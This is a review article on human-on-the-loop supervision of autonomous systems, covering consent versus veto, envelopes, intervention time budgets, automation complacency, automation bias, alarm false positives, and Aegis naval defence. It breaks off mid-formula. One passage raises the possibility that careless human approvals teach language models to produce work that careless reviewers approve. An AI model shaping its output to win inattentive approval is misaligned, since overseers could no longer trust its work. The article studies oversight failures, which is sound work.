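# Human-on-the-loop supervision of autonomous systems

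## In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop: what the terms mean

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop or override it. Air defence crews, traders, safety drivers in automated cars and people who run AI software agents all supervise machines this way, at least in principle. With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time, because the designers intended this, because communication has failed, or because the machine is too fast. American military planners took up the phrase "on the loop" in 2009, and lawyers, engineers and regulators have since used it in sometimes conflicting senses.

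The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A sensor measures something, a controller chooses an action based on the measurement, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor measures the changed situation. For example, a driverless truck might carry rock through a quarry and tip it over an edge. Its cameras detect the edge, its computer selects a spot, its hydraulics raise the bed, and the cameras record the new scene. A dispatcher in a cabin some distance away is responsible for the truck.

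If the truck stops at the edge, sends a picture to the cabin and waits for the dispatcher to press a button before tipping its load, the dispatcher is in the loop, because the path from sensor to actuator runs through a person. If the truck sends the same picture but tips its load unless the dispatcher presses stop, the dispatcher is on the loop, because the path is complete without a person but a person can interrupt it. If the picture arrives after the truck has tipped its load, the dispatcher is out of the loop, because even a good picture comes too late for the dispatcher to intervene.

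### Consent and veto

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the person in the loop as a gate that every output must pass through. It describes the person on the loop as a switch, which somebody may or may not throw, outside a process that runs to its end by default. This is the difference between consent and veto, and the two can be told apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

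The test depends on whether the truck has to wait for the dispatcher, however the interface is designed. If the truck will tip its load after thirty seconds without a response, the dispatcher has only a veto, even if the screen shows a large button marked "approve". A truck that can't tip its load without a sign-off works by consent, even if the dispatcher signs off four hundred times a day without looking up.

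A dispatcher who stays silent may have studied the picture and found nothing wrong, may be looking at another screen, or may be asleep. In each case, the truck waits under consent, causing delay, while under veto the load goes over the edge. A log that shows a month without interventions is therefore equally consistent with a vigilant dispatcher and an absent one. Baum and Laux accept that watching without intervening makes no causal difference to the particular output, but they think it still has value because a faulty output *would have* been corrected. That is true only if the person was in fact watching, which the log cannot establish.

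If the connection is lost under consent, the truck stops, just as it does when the supervisor is silent, because no approval can reach it. Under veto, the designers have to choose what happens. If they let the truck carry on, it passes from on-the-loop to out-of-the-loop operation when the radio fails, perhaps without anyone noticing. They can instead make it halt whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from the cabin, though the signal shows only that the radio works, not that anyone is at the desk. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons addressed one version of the problem. If communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft was not to select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the directive, omits this clause.

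Requiring consent is often safer than relying on a veto, but a person can approve a decision without an examination that could have changed it ("rubber-stamping"), and can decline to veto one in the same way. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor with a veto may protect people better than someone who clicks "approve" on everything. Whether that holds in a given case depends on numbers, and this section's argument about time ends with a way to estimate them.

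### Which loop?

The truck has had only one decision to make so far, but real systems make many, and the same person can have a different role in each. Baum and Laux give the example of a car whose driver must confirm every lane change, can override the route the car picks to avoid traffic, and can't intervene in emergency braking because it is over too quickly. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routing and out of the loop for braking, so the label "human-on-the-loop" would fit only one of the three functions.

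With weapons too, even older ones, whether a person is in the loop depends on which part of the operation the loop covers. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card made with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and launches the missile, which then flies to a chosen volume of air, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the interception. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the final approach. Similarly, a commander might approve a patrol, an area and a list of target types, after which the weapon fires twenty times without further human input. The commander is then in the loop for choosing the mission, but not for each shot.

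The Department of Defense avoids the difficulty by naming one decision, the selection of targets. Under its 2023 directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, so a homing missile can qualify even though nobody steers it. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, recommends that planners do something similar for every type of mission by stating where people are placed in relation to the loop, why, and what they give up in speed or safety.

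Some of the confusion comes from the history of "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three separate traditions. In aviation the phrase meant a user who prevents unintended harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons someone who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning someone whose answers help to train a model. A person who labels photographs for a training set is "in the loop" in this last sense but may have no power over what the finished system does.

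European usage is broader than the military sense. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an appointed expert group, list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches to oversight. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a web page that reproduces the wording, defines "on the loop" as the capability to intervene during a system's design cycle and to monitor its operation. An engineer who helped to design the quarry truck and now reads its performance reports would seem to qualify, even with no means of stopping it. The guidelines' "in the loop" is also looser than a requirement for consent, because it refers to the *capability* to intervene in every decision cycle, which a veto would provide. The law firm Pinsent Masons paraphrases it more loosely still, as human intervention at every stage of the AI life cycle. *Human-Centered Artificial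 Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) stretches both terms to cover requirements, design, development, use and governance. Oversight that broad may well be desirable, but saying that a system has a human on the loop in this sense does not establish whether anyone can stop it.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems. They argue that a robot has a real loop because its sensors return information and its actuators receive instructions. A system that scores people or cases, they say, draws on many sources and sends its result somewhere else, so nothing returns to where it started, and talk of a human in the loop mainly serves to reassure. They have a point about the reassurance, but consent and veto still differ when there is no literal loop. The difference is whether the machine by default acts unless somebody halts it or waits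 for a positive instruction, which Wilson and colleagues themselves list among the questions for designers.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Engineers first worked on these questions with a real control loop, the remote operation of undersea vehicles and mechanical arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could operate these machines. Steering every movement by hand was slow and tiring, and nobody could yet build a robot able to do the whole job alone. *Supervisory control* was a middle option, in which a person sets goals and limits, monitors, and intervenes occasionally, while a computer does the moment-to-moment work.

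A mechanical arm from a laboratory at MIT, where Sheridan worked, illustrates the division of labour. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded a grasping position and entered a short program that told the arm to turn the nut half a revolution, pull, and measure the resistance. If the resistance was above a limit the operator had set, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm turned it again. Otherwise the arm handed back control to signal that it had finished. While the program ran, the operator watched and could take over by moving the control stick or freeze everything with a stop button. The operator influenced the task mostly through the program and the resistance limit, and the stop button was for problems they had not foreseen.

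The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do, a combination that people handle badly.

Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a ten-level scale of automation, from a person doing everything at level 1 to a machine doing the entire task at level 10. Later writers have condensed and revised it many times. In the version that Baum and Laux quote, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. If the person doesn't respond, the computer therefore does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. Baum and Laux rightly complain that the scale treats this move from consent to veto as one more increment, when it is a change in kind. Sharkey, in *Staying in the loop* (2016),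 has nevertheless found levels of supervisory control a clearer way to classify weapons than the words "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous".

A level of automation also doesn't specify how much the machine is allowed to do. Two trucks can both run at level 6 even if one is confined to a fenced pit at walking pace and the other is allowed on public roads.

### The envelope

The envelope is the set of situations and actions, chosen beforehand, within which a machine may act by itself. In symbols, let S be the set of possible situations and A the set of possible actions. The envelope E is a subset of S × A, and the machine may take action a in situation s without approval only if the pair (s, a) belongs to E. A list of allowed actions alone would be too crude, since driving at thirty kilometres an hour is fine on a haul road but not beside a drop.

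In practice, an envelope limits place, time, kinds of action or target, and amounts and rates. The quarry truck might be allowed to tip on the north face between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., up to forty tonnes at a time and twelve loads an hour, provided nobody is within fifty metres. The Department of Defense requires weapons to complete an engagement within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intend.

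Often several parties set the envelope, with one party's limits inside another's. In Baum and Laux's example of a car, the law may set a range for the sensitivity of emergency braking, and the driver may pick a value within it. They call this limit-setting "anticipatory" and class it as a form of on-the-loop control, provided that people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. They regard a choice that nobody can revisit as merely design. The condition is useful, but it seems clearer to keep "on the loop" for someone who can still stop the action and to treat the envelope separately, since a machine can have either without the other.

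The rule against tipping in fog may be enforced through the dispatcher's handbook or the truck's software. If it is in the handbook, a person has to see the fog and press stop, so the limit is only as reliable as that person. Software works at the machine's own speed and is not subject to boredom, but it can enforce only what the machine can measure. It can enforce a distance of fifty metres, for example, but not an instruction to "use good sense near the edge".

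When a weapon reaches the limits set for it, the Department of Defense allows two responses: the weapon terminates the engagement, or it obtains further input from the operator before it continues. A request for input puts the operator in the loop for that one action, and it requires a working link and somebody to answer. Stopping requires neither, but it is not always safe. A truck that halts in a mine pit loses a few minutes, while an aircraft that stopped flying at its boundary would fall. Designers of machines that cannot safely stop have to specify a fallback, such as circling or returning to base, and test it as carefully as the main task.

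Even a well-enforced envelope cannot prevent every error. A breach is an action outside the limits, and a mechanism can in principle block every breach it can detect. An error inside the envelope is a wrong action that the limits permit. For example, if the truck tips good ore onto the waste heap at a permitted time, with a permitted load and at a safe distance from everyone, no limit prevents it.

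Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, imagines an office thermostat that learns to keep the room at what *feels* like 72 degrees Fahrenheit to its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood concludes that the thermostat was under its owner's control throughout, because it did what the owner set it to do, and that the failure was the owner's. He extends the argument to weapons that nobody can recall once they are deployed, arguing that limits set in advance can keep them under meaningful human control. This is persuasive as an argument about who is answerable, but holding the owner answerable does not protect the colleague from the cold.

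A mechanism can also miss violations because of mistaken perception, since it checks the situation as the sensors report it. If the truck's software mistakes a parked van for a boulder, the check on the fifty-metre rule will permit an action that the dispatcher would call a plain violation. Tighter limits would make some of these errors register as breaches, which the mechanism could then prevent, but they would also stop the machine from doing some useful work. The person watching has to catch the remaining errors, if they can react quickly enough.

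### How fast a veto has to be

An operator-supervised weapon, in the Department of Defense's definition, lets its operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The clause contains a condition about time, which applies well beyond weapons. Call the time between the first visible sign of an error and the point at which its harm can no longer be prevented the *time budget*. A veto is real only if

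time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect < time budget.

In an invented example, an autonomous truck turns towards an edge that rain has undermined. The brakes must receive a stop command within 10 seconds of the turn appearing on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher needs 2 seconds to notice the turn, 6 to work out what the truck is doing and 3 to decide, and the command takes 1 more to reach the brakes. This adds up to 12 seconds, so the truck goes over the edge even though the dispatcher is awake, competent and has a stop button.

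The same sum can be used to compare remedies. An instant brake would cut the total only to 11 seconds, which is still too slow. A display that marks the unsafe ground might cut the time to understand from 6 seconds to 3, bringing the total to 9, which is fast enough for the veto to work. Halving the truck's speed near the edge could also make the veto work by lengthening the time budget, without requiring the dispatcher to react any faster. This would be a change to the envelope, which is often cheaper. Distance uses up part of the budget. If the picture takes an extra second to reach a remote control room and the command takes an extra second to come back, the dispatcher has two seconds less.

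Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), doubt that such conditions can be met with modern systems. They recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a false alarm. Petrov had thirty minutes, they write, whereas today's automated systems decide in milliseconds. But the time a supervisor has to intervene depends on how fast the harm arrives, not just on how fast the system decides. If a controller sets a valve in a millisecond and the tank it fills takes an hour to overflow, the supervisor has most of an hour. Their worry is sound where harm quickly follows action, as in missile defence or electronic trading.

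Human reactions vary, so in practice the condition holds on some occasions and fails on others. This gives a simple estimate of what supervision achieves:

rate of uncorrected errors = error rate × (1 − chance of noticing × chance of acting in time).

The chance of acting in time applies only to errors the person has noticed. The formula assumes that a timely intervention is also the right one, and it leaves out the harm of stopping good actions by mistake. With invented numbers again, suppose a fleet of trucks tips 1,000 loads a day, 10 of them in error. If the dispatcher notices 70 per cent of errors and acts in time on half of those, the corrected share is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and 6.5 errors a day get through. If every intervention takes 12 seconds and the dispatcher always has only 10 seconds, the chance of acting in time is zero, and all 10 errors get through however many the dispatcher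 notices.

Requiring consent removes the time term, because the truck waits for the dispatcher. With the same 70 per cent chance of noticing, only 3 errors a day would remain. But if the dispatcher tires of the requests and the chance of noticing falls to 10 per cent, 9 errors would remain, which is worse than the 6.5 under an attentive veto. Baum and Laux's claim that a good veto can beat a perfunctory approval holds with these numbers, but it is easy to pick others with which it fails.

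The terms of the formula also affect one another. Suppose that better software cuts the errors from 10 a day to 2, and that the dispatcher, who now rarely sees one, notices only 20 per cent of them. With the same 50 per cent chance of acting in time, 1.8 errors a day get through. The quarry is much safer, but the dispatcher now prevents only one error every five days, down from three or four a day.

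## Parasuraman and Riley: misuse, disuse and abuse of automation

The quarry dispatcher was an invented example, but researchers have measured similar lapses of attention in laboratories since the early 1990s. Much of their vocabulary comes from *Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley, who worked at Honeywell, a maker of cockpit equipment. They reviewed studies and accidents from aviation, manufacturing, ground transport and medicine, and asked why operators so often trust a machine they should be checking, or switch off one that would have helped them. Part of their answer was that designers and managers push operators into both mistakes.

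### What the four words mean

*Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that the operator monitors it badly or lets its output distort a decision. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly after false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the performance of the people who must work with it. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation, consisting of whatever tasks are left over.

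Parasuraman and Riley's term "misuse" does not imply malice, whereas in current writing on AI it usually means deliberately using a system to do harm, such as using a language model to write fraudulent emails. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe misuse as inadvertent and cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground in 1995. Its satellite receiver had lost the signal and was estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. The display marked this change only with a few small letters, and the officers believed the position it showed, which looked the same as it always had. This is why Parasuraman and Riley list the visibility of the machine's state among the causes of poor monitoring, along with workload and the machine's reliability and consistency.

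Only designers and managers can commit "abuse" in this sense. One case in the 1997 review is a transit authority's policy of denying its drivers manual control in bad weather. This contributed to a collision near Washington in 1996, when a train ran past its platform in the snow and hit a parked one. Another case concerns a sensor that detects weight on an aircraft's wheels and keeps the pilot from using certain controls in flight. The sensor prevents a pilot's mistake but creates an opportunity for a designer's, because if it fails, it may also block the controls on the runway, when the pilot needs them.

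It is hard to predict whether a given operator will rely on a given machine. Trust, workload and risk all affect the decision, but they interact, and people differ a great deal. Trust matters mainly in comparison with the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), describes an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray in which people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and one subsystem failed from time to time. Some participants favoured automation and others manual control, and they rarely changed that preference within a session, even after a failure.

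The most important claim for supervision is that abuse promotes misuse and disuse. Suppose the quarry's managers are so pleased with the trucks that they also put the dispatcher in charge of the telephones and the payroll. Checking the trucks now interrupts other work, so the dispatcher checks them less often and comes to rely on them too much. Or suppose the engineers are so afraid of missing a hazard that they make the proximity alarm sensitive enough to go off for passing birds, and the dispatcher switches it off. In either case, an accident inquiry would find the dispatcher's mistake, but the cause would be a decision someone else made months earlier.

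Calling reliance excessive assumes that some amount would have been right, but the framework's definitions provide no way to work out that amount. Anyone who judges by results will call the same level of reliance misuse or good sense depending on the outcome. Much of the later dispute over the laboratory evidence comes from the lack of a standard for appropriate reliance.

### How people miss the failures of a steady machine

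Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments in which 40 people worked on a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine caught a constant 87.5 per cent of malfunctions for some participants and a constant 56.25 per cent for others. For the rest, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions.

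After about 20 minutes, the people with steady automation detected about a third of its failures, while those whose automation kept changing detected about four-fifths. In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure whatever the routine's reliability. An earlier air traffic control simulation also showed no loss of detection when a computer helped people watch for conflicts between aircraft.

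The lapses appeared when people had other work and the automation behaved the same way throughout. Boredom alone can't explain this, since watching gauges with nothing else to do is presumably duller than watching them while steering. Lapses occurred even among participants whose automation consistently missed nearly half of the malfunctions. They persisted when Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman later moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, which suggests that the problem was not simply having to look away to see the gauges.

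Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency, which the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener had defined as a state of mind with "a low index of suspicion". However, they measured missed failures rather than states of mind. Failures were also far more common in their experiment than in a working cockpit, where a crew may go years without meeting a serious one, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how large it would be on a real flight deck. The experiment does establish that a person can be awake, willing and in front of the right display and still miss most of the machine's failures.

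### Taking the machine's word for it

People can also make mistakes when a machine gives them advice. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term *automation bias* in 1996 for the habit of relying on a machine's cue instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows advice that other available information contradicts. Dzindolet and colleagues open their report with a fatal example. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer. The computer listed the matches, and the crew picked the first, as they were used to doing, but it was a beacon near Bogotá, well behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon hit a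 mountain.

Mosier and Skitka suggested that people accept a machine's answer to save effort, because they regard the computer as an expert, or because they feel less responsible when they share a task. To test the first explanation, Dzindolet and colleagues compared experiments that presented the machine's answer at different moments. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill for three-quarters of a second each, and about half of the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. A "contrast detector" also indicated whether a soldier was present. In one experiment, participants saw the detector's answer before giving their own, and the researchers told them that it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on their group. Participants erred with a probability of 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and the researchers concluded that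 misuse was more common than disuse.

The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion. A person who gives a useful adviser exactly the right weight will still err more often when the adviser is wrong than when it is right. Even someone who ignored the detector would show the same pattern if the photographs it misclassified were also hard for people. Demonstrating over-reliance requires knowing how participants should have combined the detector's output with what they had glimpsed.

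The evidence for disuse is clearer. In other experiments participants gave their own answers before seeing the detector's. They then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's in ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Some had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, so it was clearly the better choice, but 81 per cent of them still chose their own answers. In one experiment, nearly a quarter of the participants explained in writing that they trusted themselves more than the detector.

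### Taking over when automation fails

A supervisor who does notice a failure still has to respond to it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why this might be difficult. A designer who thinks that people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automated system and take over if it fails. Automation therefore removes the easier parts of the work and may make the rest harder.

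Bainbridge argues that people are poorly suited to monitoring, because even a motivated person can't effectively watch a display for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. The operator also can't check each decision as it happens if the designer chose a computer because it decides better or faster than a person. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

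Taking over from the automation is harder than monitoring it. Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice at the controls. The operator must also quickly work out what the process is doing and where it is heading, which someone already controlling the plant by hand would know. And the plant is probably behaving strangely, or the automation would not have failed, so the situation may require more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely intervene.

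Bainbridge criticizes designers who count on the operator to be as effective a safeguard as before, after removing the practice and knowledge that role depends on. The argument does not imply that the plant was safer without automation.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument. Participants solved navigation problems for a car driver with varying help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. Some decided alone, and some received recommendations. For others, the system acted once they agreed, acted unless they vetoed it, or did everything itself. The system then failed, and participants had to continue manually. They took longer to make decisions just after the failure, and the delay was greatest after full automation.

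Endsley and Kiris also questioned participants about the situation. With automation, people registered the individual facts about as well as without it, but they were worse at understanding what the facts meant for the decision. Endsley and Kiris explain that choosing requires a person to work the facts into a judgement, which watching a machine choose does not. This affects the time budget, which includes the time needed to understand the situation. A supervisor who has been watching passively may spend several seconds working out what an active operator would already know, and some supervisors, such as the crews of the Patriot missile batteries in 2003, have very few seconds to spare.

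The loss of skill takes longer to develop, so it is harder to study in a laboratory. Some of the best recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to point out polyps during examinations of the bowel. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients but did not assign them at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop. If the AI caused the drop, experienced doctors lost a noticeable part of their skill within months.

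*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper with no experiment of its own, applies Bainbridge's reasoning to people who supervise AI software agents. It cites research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests. It also describes a risk that did not arise at Bainbridge's chemical plants. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so careless approvals might teach the next model to produce work that careless people approve. This is plausible, but how much it happens in practice is an open question.

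### Why people learn to ignore alarms

An alarm seems a natural remedy for poor monitoring, because it relieves the person of the need to watch. But even a very accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time. Suppose that a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and that an alarm catches 99.9 per cent of hazards and sounds in 1 per cent of safe cases. In 100,000 cases there will be 100 hazards, and the alarm will sound for practically all of them. There will also be 99,900 safe cases, and it will sound in 999 of those. The operator hears about 1,099 alarms, of which about 100 are true. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hazard once the alarm has sounded, yields the same result:

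P(hazard | alarm) = (0.999 × 0.001) / (0.999 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

Only about 9 per cent of the alarms are true, because safe cases outnumber hazards by 999 to 1 and even a small fraction of them produces many false alarms. As a rule of thumb, most of a sensitive detector's alarms will be true only if the share of safe cases that trigger it is smaller than the share of all cases that contain a hazard, which here is 1 in 1,000.

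In their 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley describe an alarm that catches 99.9 per cent of hazards but sounds in 5.94 per cent of safe cases. If 1 case in 1,000 is hazardous, about 1 alarm in 60 signals a real hazard. They blame designers who weigh missed hazards against false alarms without considering how rare the hazard is.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, extended the point to cars, where the chance of a collision given an alarm can be low even with sensitive equipment. Suppose a detector catches about 99 per cent of impending collisions and sounds in about half a per cent of safe cases. If a collision threatens in 1 case in 1,000, about 1 alarm in 6 is true. If it threatens in 1 case in 10,000, only about 1 in 50 is. If an engineer then makes the detector more sensitive, so that it catches 99.9 per cent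 of collisions but also sounds more often in safe cases, only about 1 alarm in 286 is true.

Even a very accurate collision detector would often give false alarms in real traffic. A simulation based on traffic from a stretch of Interstate 40 in Albuquerque estimated 173 crashes for every million times that the car in front stopped. At that rate, if a detector missed 1 collision in 10,000 and sounded in only 1 safe case in 10,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. The estimate leaves out collisions that drivers avoided, so dangerous moments must be more common than it suggests, and the share of false alarms would be somewhat lower.

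If checking an alarm takes ten seconds and the hazard can kill, the operator should check every time, even if the chance of disaster is only 9 per cent. But people learn from what usually happens, which is that they interrupt their work, look, and find nothing. After ten false alarms for every real one, they respond more slowly, stop responding, or disconnect the alarm. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Approval fatigue among people who supervise AI agents may have a similar origin, since most of the requests they answer are harmless.

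Designers can make the alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss more hazards. They can also replace a single alarm with graded warnings that indicate how likely the danger is. Dzindolet and colleagues report that telling people how trustworthy an alarm was reduced the cry-wolf effect in one set of experiments. They also cite an analysis by Robert Sorkin and David Woods, who found that the best setting for an alarm by itself is not always the best setting for the alarm and its operator together. Making false alarms rare is not enough, however. An alarm that seldom sounds, and is nearly always right when it does, encourages people to take silence as proof of safety, which makes it harder for them to notice the hazards it misses.

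### Is complacency a mistake?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected that a missed failure doesn't show that anyone was complacent. A person with several things to watch can look at only one or two at a time, and it makes sense to look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong. Even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss faults that come and go between looks. To show complacency, a researcher must therefore work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

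A simple model makes the objection easier to assess. Suppose an operator looks at a machine every T minutes. Each look costs c in neglected work, faults arise at a rate of λ per minute, and each fault does k of damage per minute until the operator sees it. A fault waits T/2 minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is

c/T + λkT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/λk).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each look at a machine carries a penalty of 1 point and an unseen fault carries a penalty of 50 points a minute. To minimise the average penalty, the operator should look every 2 minutes if faults arise every 100 minutes on average, and every 20 minutes if engineers improve the machine so that faults arise only every 10,000 minutes. If a researcher counts a fault as detected only when the operator sees it within 2 minutes, the improvement lowers the detection rate from 100 per cent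 to 10 per cent, even though the operator followed the best possible policy in both cases.

The 1993 results partly fit this account. Participants caught nearly all malfunctions when they had no other tasks, and missed many more when looking at the gauges took them away from other work. But some participants had a routine that consistently missed nearly half of the malfunctions. They had good reason to check the gauges often, and rational sampling doesn't explain why they would monitor that routine less closely than others monitored one that was sometimes better.

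Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey took up the objection in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They accepted that researchers need a standard for how much checking is enough, and pointed to newer experiments that had one. In one, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults in the system. The researchers knew which readings a person had to inspect to confirm each diagnosis, so they could compare these with the readings participants actually inspected. Participants tended to inspect too few. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on where people direct their attention.

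Moray and Inagaki were right about what the early experiments could prove, and the later ones suggest that people often do check less than they should. For anyone who relies on a supervisor to prevent harm, though, the dispute may not matter much, because a fault missed by a perfectly rational operator does the same damage as one missed by a lazy operator. In the model above, telling the operator to be more careful would achieve nothing, because the operator is already looking as often as the work allows. Only the people who set the workload, design the display or limit what the machine may do can change the result. The objection thus strengthens Parasuraman and Riley's case against designers and managers, because it implies that the operator is not at fault.

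### Checking the output of AI

Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence in the research that the usual remedies of training, expertise and warnings work. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Most of that research concerned cockpits and control rooms, but experiments with language models suggest similar conclusions.

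In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, against about 85 per cent for the others. The errors therefore lowered scores substantially despite the training. The trial included no untrained doctors, so whether they would have done even worse is unknown.

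*Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. The researchers varied the quality of the first three suggestions, offered some participants money for accuracy, and required some to correct the errors they found instead of just marking them. Participants who had to make corrections, and so had extra work whenever they disagreed with the AI, put less effort into reviewing and accepted more of its wrong suggestions. This is what one would expect if people weigh the effort of checking, as Moray and Inagaki supposed. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than enthusiasts did, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. An employer could perhaps choose sceptical reviewers, but it's unclear whether their scepticism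 would survive months of mostly correct output.

Experiencing an aid's failures seems to help people more than being warned about them. In the life-support experiment, participants who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could. But this experience did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. Other experiments with the flight simulation found that briefly monitoring the gauges manually made people better at catching failures after the automation resumed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends similar measures for AI agents, including deliberate pauses, rotation of supervisors and practice of the underlying skill, though it doesn't test them.

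Reviewers could also commit to an answer before they see the machine's, so that its answer can't influence theirs. This loses much of the time the machine was supposed to save. It may also replace misuse with disuse, because people who judged the Fort Sill photographs in this order mostly kept their own answers, even after learning that the detector was better.

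## Aegis: ship defence by rules set in advance

The crew of a warship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, which leaves little time to reach their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Navies therefore let machines fire by themselves decades before American planners began using the phrase "on the loop". The best-known example is Aegis, a combat system that links the radar, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. The crew can let it fire automatically at anything that meets conditions they entered beforehand, and they can stop it.

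*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces the idea to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, when large numbers of aircraft dived at American ships. In the late 1950s an American air defence network called SAGE began to combine reports from many radars and show its operators which defences could reach each intruder. The Navy had started work in 1956 on a smaller version for its task forces. In both systems, people ordered the shots.

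Anti-ship missiles left less time to give orders. In 1973 the Navy put a prototype of Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, aboard the USS *King*. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes the automatic fire control of Sea Sparrow, a short-range ship-defence missile, as "manned only to intervene", which amounts to on-the-loop supervision. Aegis and the Army's Patriot followed in the 1980s. Work explains that both have an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle.

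### How long a crew has

Some anti-ship missiles skim a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar for most of their flight. The distance in kilometres at which the radar can first detect one is roughly

d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

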